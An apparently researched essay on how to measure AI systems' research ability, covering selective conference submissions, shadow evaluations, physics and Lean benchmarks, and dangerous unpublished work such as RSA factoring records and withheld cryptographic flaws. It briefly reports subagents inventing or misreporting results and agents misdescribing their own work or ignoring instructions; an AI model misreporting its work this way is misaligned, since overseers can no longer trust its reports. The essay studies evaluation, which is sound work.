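Zochi's paper is the best evidence of the three that an AI system can do most of the work behind a good conference paper. Jailbreaking suits such a system because a program can score each attempt, as SPICE did for Koza's circuits. But Intology says it submitted only this paper because it thought this one was valuable enough, and it doesn't say how many others it held back. So we know Zochi's best work, with careful human checking, met ACL's standard in 2025, but not how good its typical work was.

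### The arithmetic of repeated submission

If each of a system's papers has a chance p of acceptance and its developer submits n of them, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per paper | 5 papers | 10 papers | 20 papers | 50 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |

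A system whose papers each have only a 10% chance of acceptance has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance in 20 submissions. This assumes that the submissions are independent. Extra submissions help less if all the papers share a weakness, and more if the developer learns from each rejection.

An accepted paper can be evidence for or against a system's ability, depending on how many papers the developer submitted and what it discloses about the rest. Suppose a strong system's papers pass peer review half the time and a weak system's pass 10% of the time. If each developer submits one paper, an acceptance is five times as likely to come from the strong system. If each submits 20 and announces only that at least one was accepted, the announcement is almost no evidence, because it is just 1.14 times as likely to come from the strong system. If a developer reports that exactly one of 20 was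 accepted, that result is about 14,000 times as likely to come from the weak system.

This can happen even if every developer is honest. If 20 companies with weak systems each submit one paper, there is again an 88% chance that at least one will be accepted, and the companies whose papers are rejected have little reason to announce it.

Choosing among drafts before submission has a similar effect. Suppose 10% of a system's drafts would pass review. A draft picked at random would have a 10% chance of passing, but if people could always recognise a passing draft, a draft they picked from 24 would have a 92% chance. Real people's choices fall somewhere in between, so part of the credit for an accepted paper belongs to whoever chose the draft.

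### What developers should disclose

For an acceptance to count as evidence of research capability, its developer should disclose at least the following:

- every paper by the system that anyone submitted, to any venue, with the result
- how many ideas, experiments and drafts there were, and how people chose among them
- everything people contributed, including the topic, data, instructions written for the venue, edits, checks and replies to reviewers
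- the venue's track and acceptance rate, the scores, what the reviewers knew, and whether AI wrote any of the reviews
- the code and logs, so that others can look for faults that the reviewers could not see.

The first item matters most, and it's much more convincing if the developer commits to a number in advance. Yamada and colleagues meet nearly all these conditions, which is partly why their experiment has attracted such specific criticism. Much less is public about Carl and Zochi.

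Fujimura went further than Yamada and colleagues at the drafting stage and reported all five runs of a research agent. He separates three decisions that people usually make or share in: setting the research area, choosing the question, and selecting which outputs to show. In his study, people made only the first. He registered four of the runs in advance and discloses that he decided to count the fifth, the pilot, after seeing three of the later results. He also describes the 13 development runs that came before. However, the study reports no acceptance by human reviewers. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level, but AI reviewers are often too generous.

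### A conference for AI authors

A venue can also require every submission to disclose how AI was used. Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, was open to papers from any field as long as AI had done most of the work. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025) reports that 48 of the 314 submissions, or 15%, were accepted, and that every paper had to explain what people and AI had done at each stage. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025) lists both accepted and rejected papers, with their scores and a rating of how autonomously the AI had worked.

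This solves much of the problem of missing failures, although people could still choose which papers to submit. But Agents4Science had no ordinary human papers for comparison. The 48 were the best of the AI-led submissions, and those submissions as a whole might have been better or worse than what people submit elsewhere. AI reviewers did the first round, using the NeurIPS guidelines, and human experts assessed only the top-rated papers, so a good paper that the AI reviewers disliked would never have reached a person.

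### Rules against AI-written papers

Most venues don't allow this kind of test. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference prohibits purely AI-written papers but that conferences usually can't detect them reliably.

NeurIPS (2026) tried to enforce such a rule in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI in their research but had to write the paper themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a text into passages and estimates whether each contains AI writing. Pangram flagged every passage in 273 of 969 papers, or 28%.

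The chairs then switched to shorter passages of about 100 words, to avoid punishing people for a few AI-edited sentences. They rejected 178 papers (18%) without review. Of these, 77 had AI writing in at least 90% of their passages. Another 79 had at least 80%, along with other grounds for suspicion, such as a second rejected paper by the same author. The last 22 had at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. For another 123 papers, the chairs asked for proof of human work, such as a version history from before and after the AI edits.

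The rule makes acceptance harder to use as a test of AI research. A paper written by an AI system breaks the rule however good the research is. But if a person rewrites the paper in their own words, it could comply, even if AI ran every experiment. A rejection under the rule is therefore not evidence that the research was bad, and an accepted paper may still report research done by AI.

Developers need special permission to run the test honestly, as Sakana AI did, and they will mostly get it from smaller venues with lower standards. Less honest developers can submit in secret and announce only their successes. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) similarly complains that bans on AI authorship encourage researchers to hide or play down what AI did.

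The NeurIPS chairs have a strong counterargument, which is that AI-written papers leave reviewers to check what the authors should have checked. A proper test would add much more of that work. To estimate a system's acceptance rate to within about ten percentage points, a developer would need to submit 80 to 100 papers. At three reviews each, that is up to 300 reviews for one version of one system.

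Reviewers are already short of time. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers research on the inner workings of neural networks, received 143 submissions in 2024 and 801 in 2026. Its chairs studied the change using Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Papers with a lot of AI-written text were accepted much less often, and more than 90% of spotlight papers had AI writing in less than a quarter of their passages.

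This is weak evidence that AI does worse research than people, because the detector only measures writing style. People who let AI write a whole paper may also have put less care into the research, while a paper whose experiments were all done by AI would count as human-written if a person wrote the text. AI also wrote some of the reviews. For 24 heavily AI-written papers that had both a human and an AI-written review, the AI-written one scored the paper 1.38 points higher on average, so AI reviews may have helped some AI-written papers get accepted.

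Some AI-written text also gets into main conferences unannounced. The NeurIPS chairs mention that Pangram classed 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. If ICLR accepted about a quarter of the 19,490 papers under review, that would be around 50 papers. Nobody knows how much of the research in them AI did, so they are weak evidence of any system's ability.

### The case for counting acceptances

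The best defence of acceptance as a test is that we also apply it to people. Universities hire researchers partly for their publications, without asking how many drafts they discarded, so it may seem unfair to hold an AI to a stricter standard.

Unlike AI systems, people can't make many attempts. Schneider estimates that a graduate student might need a whole semester for a first accepted workshop paper. The AI Scientist needs at most 15 hours and, by its developers' estimate, about $140 per paper. Twenty attempts would cost around $2,800 and could run at the same time, whereas a student might need ten years. A person's publication record is informative partly because it comes from a small number of attempts, but developers can run an AI system as many times as they like.

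Acceptances may also understate what a system can do, because a paper with a good idea can be rejected for poor execution. Yamada and colleagues found that an early version of The AI Scientist had proposed much the same idea that a human team later carried out better and published in a physics journal in 2025. This is encouraging, but the early experiments produced about 600 ideas, so one match with a later success is not very surprising.

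A stronger argument rests on the trend across models rather than any single acceptance. When Yamada and colleagues compared 11 language models, the rise in AI-reviewer scores from older to newer models was far too strong to be chance. Papers also improved when the system could make more experimental attempts. Each model wrote only three to six papers, and better writing may explain part of the rise. But those models date from 2025 or earlier, and it would be strange if much stronger models had not improved the research as well as the writing.

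Human reviewers could measure the same trend more convincingly. Suppose a workshop agreed to review 20 unfiltered papers from an old model and 20 from a new one in the same year, without telling reviewers which model wrote each paper. If the old model's papers each had a 10% chance of acceptance and the new model's each had a 50% chance, we would expect the workshop to accept two of the old model's papers and ten of the new model's. The old model would have less than a 1% chance of matching or beating the new one.

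## What do expert grading and proof checking show that acceptance does not?

Even in a well-designed workshop trial, reviewers would spend only a few hours on each paper and rarely look at its code. One alternative is to have people who have spent months on the same question grade the agent's work. Another is to use questions whose answers a person or program can check. In the second half of 2026, agents failed badly when graded by these experts but did extremely well on the checkable questions.

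### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues ran tests they call shadow evaluations on two unpublished papers. The agent attempted the same question as each paper, and the researchers behind that paper graded the attempt as they would a conference submission. They knew the question better than almost any conference reviewer would.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The other was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data and become less accurate without warning when new data differ from their examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when the difference reduces accuracy.

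For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 of credit for model calls, additional credit for computing, a virtual machine and web access. It could start subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a NeurIPS referee would. Both agents originally had five days, but the team gave them a sixth because each one's reviewer still rated its draft below acceptance. People also fixed a software bug and asked for clearer writing, but gave no hints about the research.

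| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The written reviews are more informative than the grades. The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, knew from experience that those signals don't work, but he called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy. He also recognised the agent's replacement alarm as a version of two published methods. The alarm beat two rivals on synthetic data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data (0.5 is no better than guessing).

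David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found a similar problem with its measurements. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. This can make the control look better than it is.

### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues also studied the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures.

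1. The agents had poor judgment about what a publishable result needs. They relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented inconclusive failures as findings.
2. They responded to serious criticism without much creativity. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the points that the human graders later made. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
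3. They rarely went back to the beginning. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours, then kept to its negative result for the rest of the project.
4. They managed time and money badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
5. They stopped following instructions. Both papers were over the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

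Dropping an idea after a small test is a worse mistake than it may seem. Suppose an approach has a 30% chance of working. A quick test would detect this 30% of the time if it works, and would wrongly report success 5% of the time if it doesn't. After a negative result, the chance that the approach works is still

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 24%

A larger test that detects a working approach 90% of the time would reduce the chance to about 4%. The agents treated the first kind of result as if it were the second.

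The engineering went much better than people had predicted. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents fixed every technical problem except one bug in their scaffold, OpenClaw. They were also fairly honest. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Reporting was much less accurate in ResearchArena, where most papers misdescribed what the agent had done.

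### How far two rejections go

To check whether the scaffold was the cause, the team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for large experiments or writing. It did find real data of the right kind but again produced no original contribution. OpenClaw therefore probably wasn't the main cause, although its bug had forced 14 restarts in the first TabPFN run and five in the personas run.

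Two rejections are weak evidence about the success rate. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. If 20 papers all failed, the same reasoning would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 14%. The logs add a good deal to the two grades because they show how the agents failed, and the failures were similar in every run.

The graders also co-authored the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Africa remarked in a side note that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, but added that this didn't belong in the review. There was no human comparison, since nobody asked another researcher to attempt either question in six days, and the original papers were only submissions.

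Some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this, and in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* they say they would like people who disagree to join future tests. They have also released the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public.

Both models are now out of date. The team planned to repeat the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but has apparently not published results. Other evidence suggests that newer models have not closed the gap. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early results from the InnovationEval test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

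In another new test, *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists suggest untried follow-ups to their own published papers. Because the scientists supply the direction, a bad result can't be due to the agent choosing a bad question. Graders have no finished study to compare the agent's work with, so they have to judge it directly.

### Fifty physics calculations

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. They asked specialists for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Many contributors changed part of a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so that the old answer no longer applied.

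One problem is to calculate the Page time in a model of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper contains the solution to a similar problem in five dimensions. A solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically without making errors at the points where the equations break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

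The agents had to give numerical answers, so graders didn't have to decide whether two long formulas were equivalent. The agents worked once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost per problem, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
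| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

(GLM's cost is at list price. Its better score without the web is largely due to one early sign error, which spoiled a whole set of linked problems.)

A score of 49 out of 50 in a single run is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Astra's only failure was a problem that no agent solved, which required finding an equation that produces a given curve.

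The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked them, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra had been right every time. An expert's answer key can therefore be wrong, and if an agent and an expert made the same mistake, nobody would have a reason to recheck the answer. Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely and means that some answers could have leaked.

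Leaked answers probably can't explain such a high score. But the small effect of web search suggests that the best models have memorised much of the physics literature, including formulas that a person would have to look up. That helps a lot with variations on published problems, which Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems. They deliberately left out important open problems and advised contributors to publish solutions to those instead.

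### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has an even stricter test. In Lean, someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, so a wrong proof fails however well it is written.

A developer can therefore try as many times as it likes without weakening the evidence that the result is true. If each of 10,000 attempts independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and the proof is as valid as one found on the first attempt. With peer review, repeated attempts also raise the chance that a bad paper is accepted. The number of attempts still matters for judging how capable or expensive the system is.

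Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem that is true in Lean but isn't the one they had in mind. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

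The Navier–Stokes problem shows how much depends on the exact statement. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The official prize problem has four versions, and a proof of any one wins. Versions A and B say that a fluid with a smooth start and no outside force stays smooth forever. C and D say that for some smooth start and smooth force it doesn't. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. That settled the prize question, but not whether a fluid with no outside force can also break down.

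### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

OpenAI says it started work on September 1, 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It assigned agents to all the open prize problems, with different groups trying to prove and disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture. It also gave them easier problems, and about 100 agents solved one of these in roughly 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force.

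This persuaded OpenAI that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. The company moved agents from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler proof, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The successful effort used about 130 billion output tokens. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that a customer would have paid about $15 million.

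A Lean certificate doesn't record who did which part of the work. The agents did the mathematics, but people decided which problem deserved the resources and arranged for ideas to spread between groups.

### The dispute over credit

The approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid. They built solutions in infinitely many layers. Tao (2026) explains that the larger, slower-varying parts of the flow amplify the finer ones until the fluid breaks down. By 2023 they could do this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an outside force that wasn't smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work.

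One of those teams was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Using models from several companies, they got the method to work for the Euler equations with a smooth force on August 15, and had a Lean-checked proof a week later. They wanted more time to make the proof readable, but published on September 7 because OpenAI had heard about it. OpenAI announced its own result the next morning.

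Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. Live Science reports that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. He says he isn't accusing anyone and doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data. But he was alarmed to hear that OpenAI's proof used a smooth force, because few people were working with them.

OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force. It also said in its announcement that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

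The two sides also disagree about what happened in private. Buckmaster says Bubeck pushed to have Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies trying to take away credit for Alpöge's work but has apologised for a remark about Buckmaster's career, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

Lean can't show where a proof's ideas came from. It would have accepted the same proof whether the agents had found every idea themselves, taken most of them from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, or benefited from Buckmaster's drafts. It would also have accepted a formal version of GPT-5's proof about error-correcting codes, which Noga Alon had already published. Judging independence requires the prompts, the logs and the training data. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts, but prompts can't show what the model learned in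 training.

### True proofs that nobody understands yet

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks this and two other new results by how well people had "digested" them. The best digested is a readable proof about the Euler equations by Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu. Second is the Navier–Stokes proof, which has a clear general strategy but still needs a proper write-up. The last is Alpöge's enormous proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which he produced with an internal AI model and which exists only in Lean.

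Journal reviewers would struggle with a proof like the last one because they would first have to work out what the argument is, but Lean can still verify it. Reviewers can judge whether a paper is clear and important, which Lean can't, but they may easily miss an error on page 60. Someone who relied only on acceptances would have to wait, perhaps for years, to count one of the strongest mathematical results an AI system has produced.

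### Why agents can pass one test and fail another

Agents can solve a famous open problem but can't write a decent conference paper. We can't attribute this difference entirely to the kind of question, because the tests used different systems. The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8 and $3,000 of credit, while OpenAI used a much stronger unreleased model and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

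The kind of question probably matters. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist first has to develop a theory, find a good question about it, and turn that question into a calculation. Their test begins after these steps. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are bad at switching to an easier, equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. They can't quantify this, and other physicists may have seen something different, but Kirgis and colleagues found much the same weakness in the logs.

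The TabPFN question was quite precise, since it specified what the alarm should detect and what information it could use. The agent could also measure how well an alarm worked, but it had to choose the data for that measurement and chose badly. In the Navier–Stokes problem, people had fixed the standard of success in advance, so a group of agents couldn't make the problem easier by choosing a convenient test.

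OpenAI's set-up also compensated for the agents' failure to backtrack. A single agent that commits too early to a bad approach wastes its whole project. If hundreds of agents commit early to different approaches, some may be on a good one, and Codex can pass their ideas to the rest. This is expensive, and it only works if there is a way to identify which approaches are making progress. In mathematics, people or programs can do this by checking intermediate results. An AI research project may have no comparable check until somebody runs a large experiment.

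### Ideas before and after execution

Researchers can also test judgment by asking people to carry out an AI system's ideas. Chenglei Si and colleagues did this with proposals about language models. In their first study, from 2024, experts who didn't know the source rated AI proposals about 0.8 points higher for novelty, on a ten-point scale, than proposals by human researchers. Gupta and Pruthi later found that some of the AI proposals closely matched published methods.

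In a second study, in 2025, each of 43 researchers spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from AI or people. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

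This is good evidence that reviewers can't reliably judge an idea from a proposal. An unfamiliar combination of methods looks novel in a proposal, but it may be unfamiliar because people had good reasons not to try it. The study is weaker evidence about current systems, since the ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only one field.

Researchers have tried to take account of this result in later tests. Reviewers for *IdeaTaste* rate a proposal's feasibility and chance of success as well as its originality, but these ratings are still predictions. Kanke's test is much closer to Si's second study, because a program attempted every proposed experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were among the agents that showed no clear skill at choosing in that test, so the difficulty seems to persist in newer models.

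### Cost and coverage

| Method | Cost | What it tests | Resistance to leakage | What success certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference acceptance | Cheap for the developer, but takes several reviewers' time | Potentially all of research, though people may have done parts | Low, because reviewers may not find the source | A few experts thought the paper good enough |
| Shadow evaluation | Thousands of dollars and days of expert time per paper | Work on an open question that people chose | High until the original paper appears | People who know the question well approve of the answer |
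| Unpublished calculations | A few dollars per attempt, plus expert time to write each problem | Well-posed questions | Fairly high until the answers appear | The final answer matches the expert's |
| Machine-checked proof | From very little to millions of dollars | Mathematics that someone can state formally | None for originality, since a copied proof also passes | The formal statement is true |
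| Carrying out ideas | More than 100 hours of work per idea in Si's study | Choice and design of a project | Low, because reviewers may not find the source | The idea still looks good after someone has tried it |

Tests of whole projects that agents can finish quickly fall between the cheap calculations and the shadow evaluations. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) covers physics research from start to finish, and a run with GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took 1.7 hours and cost $27 on average. At that price, a developer could run 100 projects for less than the cost of one shadow evaluation, but somebody would still have to grade them.

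Shadow evaluations are the most promising of these methods for open questions. Running them on 20 papers would cost up to $60,000 in model calls, plus computing, but raising the money would be easier than finding 20 groups willing to hand over an unpublished question and spend days grading the answer. Each question also becomes unusable once its paper is public, as the personas paper already is. If the groups also graded a human attempt made under the same time limit, without knowing which answer was which, this would resolve most of the objections to the first two.

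## Which dangerous research would never be patented or published?

Many people follow AI's research ability because they worry about what someone could do with it, such as breaking the encryption that protects bank accounts or making a dangerous virus. Patents and accepted papers would be a poor source of warning even if examiners and reviewers never made a mistake, because they cover only work that is new and that somebody wants to make public. The most harmful work may be neither new nor something anyone wants to publish.

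### Factoring records from old software

RSA, one of the most common encryption schemes, relies on large numbers, each the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* By 2020 the longest one anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits (binary digits) long.

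*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how the factoring record was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number with help from the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

Neither result needed new mathematics. Lu started from a well-known algorithm and a free program that implements it, according to a Slovak summary of his account, kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The agents helped him to move the slowest parts onto GPUs, the chips that AI companies own in huge numbers, and to tune the settings. The computation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu priced at $414,000. He estimates that he cut the cost of the main stage to about a tenth of the previous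 public best. Weis's number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

Modern RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits and are still safe from this method. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the records, estimates that such a key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as Weis's number. But some old systems still use 1,024-bit keys, which are only about 30 times as hard to factor as Weis's number, according to the standard formula for the algorithm's running time. Factoring one would take around 900 GPU-years, or $28 million at the price Lu paid. The true cost is probably higher, because longer numbers also need more memory. Many governments and large companies could afford this, though a petty criminal could not.

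A patent examiner would probably call running a known method on faster chips obvious. A paper would have a better chance, since a leading cryptography conference published in 2020 an account of an earlier factoring record, though that paper also compared the difficulty of two important problems. Lu and Weis didn't need approval from either an examiner or a reviewer. Weis's announcement, *RSA-896* (2026), contains little more than the number and its two factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them.

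Another attack on RSA from the same month had a similar history, though it involved no AI. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* describes how a team forged signatures for 1,024-bit RSA with a new implementation of a 2007 method. The attack works only on signatures that lack the usual formatting, so most real systems are safe from it. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November Google DeepMind's agents and a group of cryptographers found ways to make both forgery and factoring cheaper at this key length.

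An attack can be published nineteen years before anyone makes it practical. Making it practical is mostly engineering, which AI agents are very good at, and an attacker gains nothing from being original.

### Uplift trials in biology

One of the main worries in biology is that a person with little training could repeat something experts have already done. Repeating earlier work is a weak test of research ability, but it may be enough for someone who wants to cause harm.

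Researchers measure this risk with uplift trials. They recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same harmless task, which needs skills similar to those used in the dangerous research. They also get the same time and access to the internet, but only one group gets an AI model. Graders who don't know which group a person was in then score the results. If a share p₁ of people succeed with the model and p₀ succeed without it, the uplift is the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀.

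*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one of the few trials in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, who worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

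The models may still have helped. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the full sequence. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22% or more.

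Trials on paper have found much larger effects. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it asked people to write plans rather than do laboratory work. Plans by people with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The two trials differ too much to compare directly, but it's plausible that a model helps much more with planning than with the manual skills that novices lack. All of these models are now several generations old, so neither trial is good evidence about what the best current models could do.

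Even a participant who finished every task in an uplift trial would have produced nothing that a journal or patent office would consider new. The trial can still detect the danger because it measures what people can do with a model, whether or not anyone has done it before.

### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Some dangerous results are new, but the people who find them have a good reason to keep them secret. Two sets of AI discoveries in cryptography, announced just over four months apart, illustrate this.

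*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

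On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced more serious discoveries. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

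Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that they are withholding their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) says Google had also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could if they spent enough on computing.

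Anthropic had also published papers on cryptography shortly before the government's public warning of December 2. But according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the Financial Times reported that the unpublished discoveries had prompted the warning. Anyone who judged the danger from the published papers would have missed those discoveries.

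Withholding dangerous findings can even make a company's publications decline while its models become much more dangerous. Suppose the models find 20 weaknesses in one year. The company withholds the four that affect systems in use and publishes the other 16. The next year, better models find 25 weaknesses, but 15 affect systems in use, so the company publishes only ten, a drop of more than a third.

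Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how capable the models are. Outsiders can't tell how many attempts the discoveries took or how much the companies' cryptographers contributed.

A company could in principle demonstrate an attack without revealing how it works. Lu announced his record by posting a 130-digit number that anyone could divide into the challenge number, and explained his method six days later. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), that a complete attack is easy to check because people can see whether it recovers a key. A method that only makes an attack somewhat faster is much harder to check. If an attack would work but nobody has paid for the computing, there is no recovered key to show.

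### The request to pause

The New York Times reported in early December that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked the two companies to pause this research. It also wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with the agency. Faisal notes that neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed this. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied, and that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. On December 7, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the agency was still considering limits.

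Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cite Goldwasser in their statement and argue similarly that the weaknesses have always been there, other researchers may find them, and an early discovery gives defenders time to act.

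This argument is strong for cryptography because defenders can use the time to switch to replacement standards that already exist. Both companies have moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The argument is weaker when no defense is ready, as might be the case for a new pathogen. It also doesn't fully answer the worry about theft. If foreign researchers are years away from finding a weakness themselves, they could get it sooner by stealing a poorly secured American discovery.

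A small, well-guarded team might address some concerns on both sides because it could keep looking for weaknesses while limiting who knows about them. A full pause would leave everyone relying on researchers in other countries to be slower or more responsible. Either policy would reduce what the public can learn about AI's abilities from published cryptography.

### Secrecy orders

Governments can also keep an invention out of the patent record. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. The government can renew this one-year order indefinitely. An applicant who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

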